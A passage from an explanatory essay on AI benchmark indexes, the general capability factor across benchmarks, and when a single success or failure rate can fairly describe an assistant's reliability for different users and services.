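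Even when an index is used only to rank models, the ranking depends on which tests it includes. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. For software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. A software company that followed the overall ranking would have picked the model that was weaker at software engineering.

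Different models can also come first on different composite scores. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering.

One remedy is to choose weights that suit the buyer. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for different professions. Each index weights capabilities by how often the profession's work requires them. The finance and accounting index gives 30 percent to multi-step office work and 25 percent to business knowledge. An accountancy firm would probably get a more useful ranking from this index than from the general one, but it still would not learn how often an assistant fails.

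### One ability behind many scores

A general ranking can be useful because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in how they ranked models. For benchmarks of different types, such as mathematics and coding, the median was still 0.68.

Researchers often study this agreement with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied it to 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on 12 benchmarks. A single combination captured 79.4 percent of the variation.

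Zhu then predicted each configuration's scores on four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, using only its average on the other eleven. The average accounted for 77 percent of the variation in those scores. Using three factors instead raised this to 81 percent, a real but small improvement.

Other analyses also find one dominant factor, though its size varies:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts its share at 75 percent for 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Its data came from Artificial Analysis, as Zhu's did, so the two results are not independent.
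- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90 percent, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks.
- Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half.

Ilić and Gignac suggested in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) that their figure was somewhat inflated because many of their tests were similar.

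A model's general ability also takes very little testing to estimate. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) gave each new model 16 carefully chosen questions and used the answers to predict its scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. Their method combined a general ability with several narrower ones and did better than a general ability alone.

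An error of 7 percentage points may not matter much to someone drawing up a shortlist. But if the predicted success rate is 90 percent and the true rate is 83 percent, the assistant fails on 17 percent of requests instead of 10. If the true rate is 97 percent, it fails on only 3 percent.

Tests agree partly because researchers compare very different models. Epoch AI points out that a model from 2019 will lose to one from 2025 on almost any test, so including both raises the correlations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor in another large collection of results appeared to be mostly a stand-in for model size.

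When Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share of the variation the benchmarks shared fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the data were too limited to confirm a real drop. In Krakauer's data, the main component's share fell from 92 percent for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent for those released from September 2024, but the later group had only four models. Buyers usually choose between recent models, so the general factor may help them less than the largest percentages suggest.

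Some of the remaining variation is systematic. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models and found that a general ability plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted answers better than a general ability alone. Epoch AI found a weak second pattern, in which Claude models tended to be better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than their general scores implied.

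Epoch AI gives two possible reasons for the general factor. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but in the second case a high score would be weak evidence about a kind of request that no developer had worked on. Epoch AI regards the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation.

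### Why correlation doesn't mean equal reliability

Even a perfect correlation between two tasks would not show that an assistant is equally reliable at both. Suppose three models have these success rates:

| Model | Rewriting | Tax questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 50% |
| B | 95% | 60% |
| C | 99% | 70% |

The correlation between the two columns is 1, and a single component captures all the variation. A buyer who knew only the rewriting scores could correctly pick C as the best model for tax. But C fails on 30 percent of tax questions and 1 percent of rewriting tasks.

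The analysis can't detect this gap because it first subtracts each task's average. The averages are 95 percent for rewriting and 60 percent for tax, so subtracting them removes the 35-point difference between the tasks. A's scores become −4 and −10, B's become 0 and 0, and C's become +4 and +10. Dividing by each task's standard deviation (4 and 10) then gives −1, 0 and +1 for both tasks.

Real models can have large gaps of this kind too. Sebastian Raschka reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 on the Intelligence Index, with 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. The science tests may be harder and scored differently, so these numbers don't show that the model is unusually weak at science. But a scientist who relied on the overall score could expect too much of the model.

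### A fixed service with a narrow job

An overall rate is easier to defend when a service does only a few things. Suppose a parcel company's assistant can only track parcels, change delivery dates and explain refunds. The company keeps the same version, logs every request, and has staff mark 1,000 randomly chosen requests. If 40 failed, the estimated failure rate is 4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.8 to 5.2 percent.

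A random sample contains each kind of request, in each wording, in roughly the proportions customers use, so the company doesn't need to work out an operational profile. The overall rate is therefore sound even if the assistant is much worse at some requests than others. With 10,000 requests a month, the company can expect 280 to 520 failures and staff its helpline accordingly.

The overall failure rate will change if the mix of requests changes. Suppose the assistant fails on 13 percent of refund questions and 3 percent of everything else. If refund questions rise from 10 to 40 percent of requests after Christmas, the overall failure rate rises from 4 to 7 percent. The company could anticipate this by tracking the share of refund questions, without marking any more answers.

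A customer asking about a refund still faces a 13 percent chance of failure, so the overall rate is useful mainly to the company.

### When the mix hardly matters

If an assistant does all its jobs about equally well, the mix of requests makes little difference. In the earlier formula, R = Σ wᵢsᵢ, the shares wᵢ add up to 1. If m is the lowest success rate of any class and M the highest, then

m = Σ wᵢm ≤ Σ wᵢsᵢ ≤ Σ wᵢM = M

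The average always lies between the lowest and highest class rates. If every class has a success rate between 97 and 99 percent, a published figure of 98 percent is within 1 point of the true average for any mix of those classes.

Two users' figures differ even less if their requests are similar. If d is the share of one user's requests that would have to change class to match the other's mix, their overall figures can differ by at most d × (M − m). Rewriting made up 90 percent of the office manager's requests and 20 percent of the bookkeeper's, so d is 0.70. With success rates of 95 and 60 percent, the limit is 0.70 × 35 = 24.5 points, which is the gap between their figures of 91.5 and 67 percent. With rates of 99 and 97 percent, the limit would be 1.4 points. On the two reading tests, changing the mix also hardly moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimate.

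This limit applies only to measured classes, and only if the rates hold for each user's way of asking. A user who leaves out important facts may see a rate much lower than the lowest published one.

Reliability figures of 97 and 99 percent can also be seen as far apart, because they mean failure rates of 3 and 1 percent, a threefold difference. In 1,000 requests, a user with 97 percent reliability would have 30 failures and a user with 99 percent would have 10, although both would expect 20 from the published figure of 98 percent.

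Which comparison matters depends on the consequences of a failure. Someone who uses an assistant to tidy up emails would barely notice the extra two failures in every hundred, but a payroll office would have three times as many errors to correct by hand.

For such users, a provider could publish the failure rate of the worst class instead of the average. "No more than 3 percent of requests fail in any class" is still a single figure, and it holds for every mix of the classes tested. It would be too pessimistic for most people, and the provider would still have to test every class to support it.

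### Conditions for relying on one figure

Which conditions apply depends on what the reader wants to do with the figure:

- To choose between models, the reader needs an index whose tests resemble the intended work, and a gap between the models larger than the uncertainty in their scores.
- To use a general score as a rough guide to an untested task, the reader needs evidence that the score predicts success on similar tasks among models of about the same age. To turn it into a success rate, they also need to know how hard the task is for models.
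- To forecast the total number of failures in a service, its operator needs a clear definition of failure, a random sample of real requests, an unchanged version and a steady mix.
- To apply one rate to users with different mixes, the reader needs measured rates for every class those users need, obtained from requests worded as they would word them. The failure rates must also be close enough that knowing the exact one would not change how the reader uses or checks the assistant.
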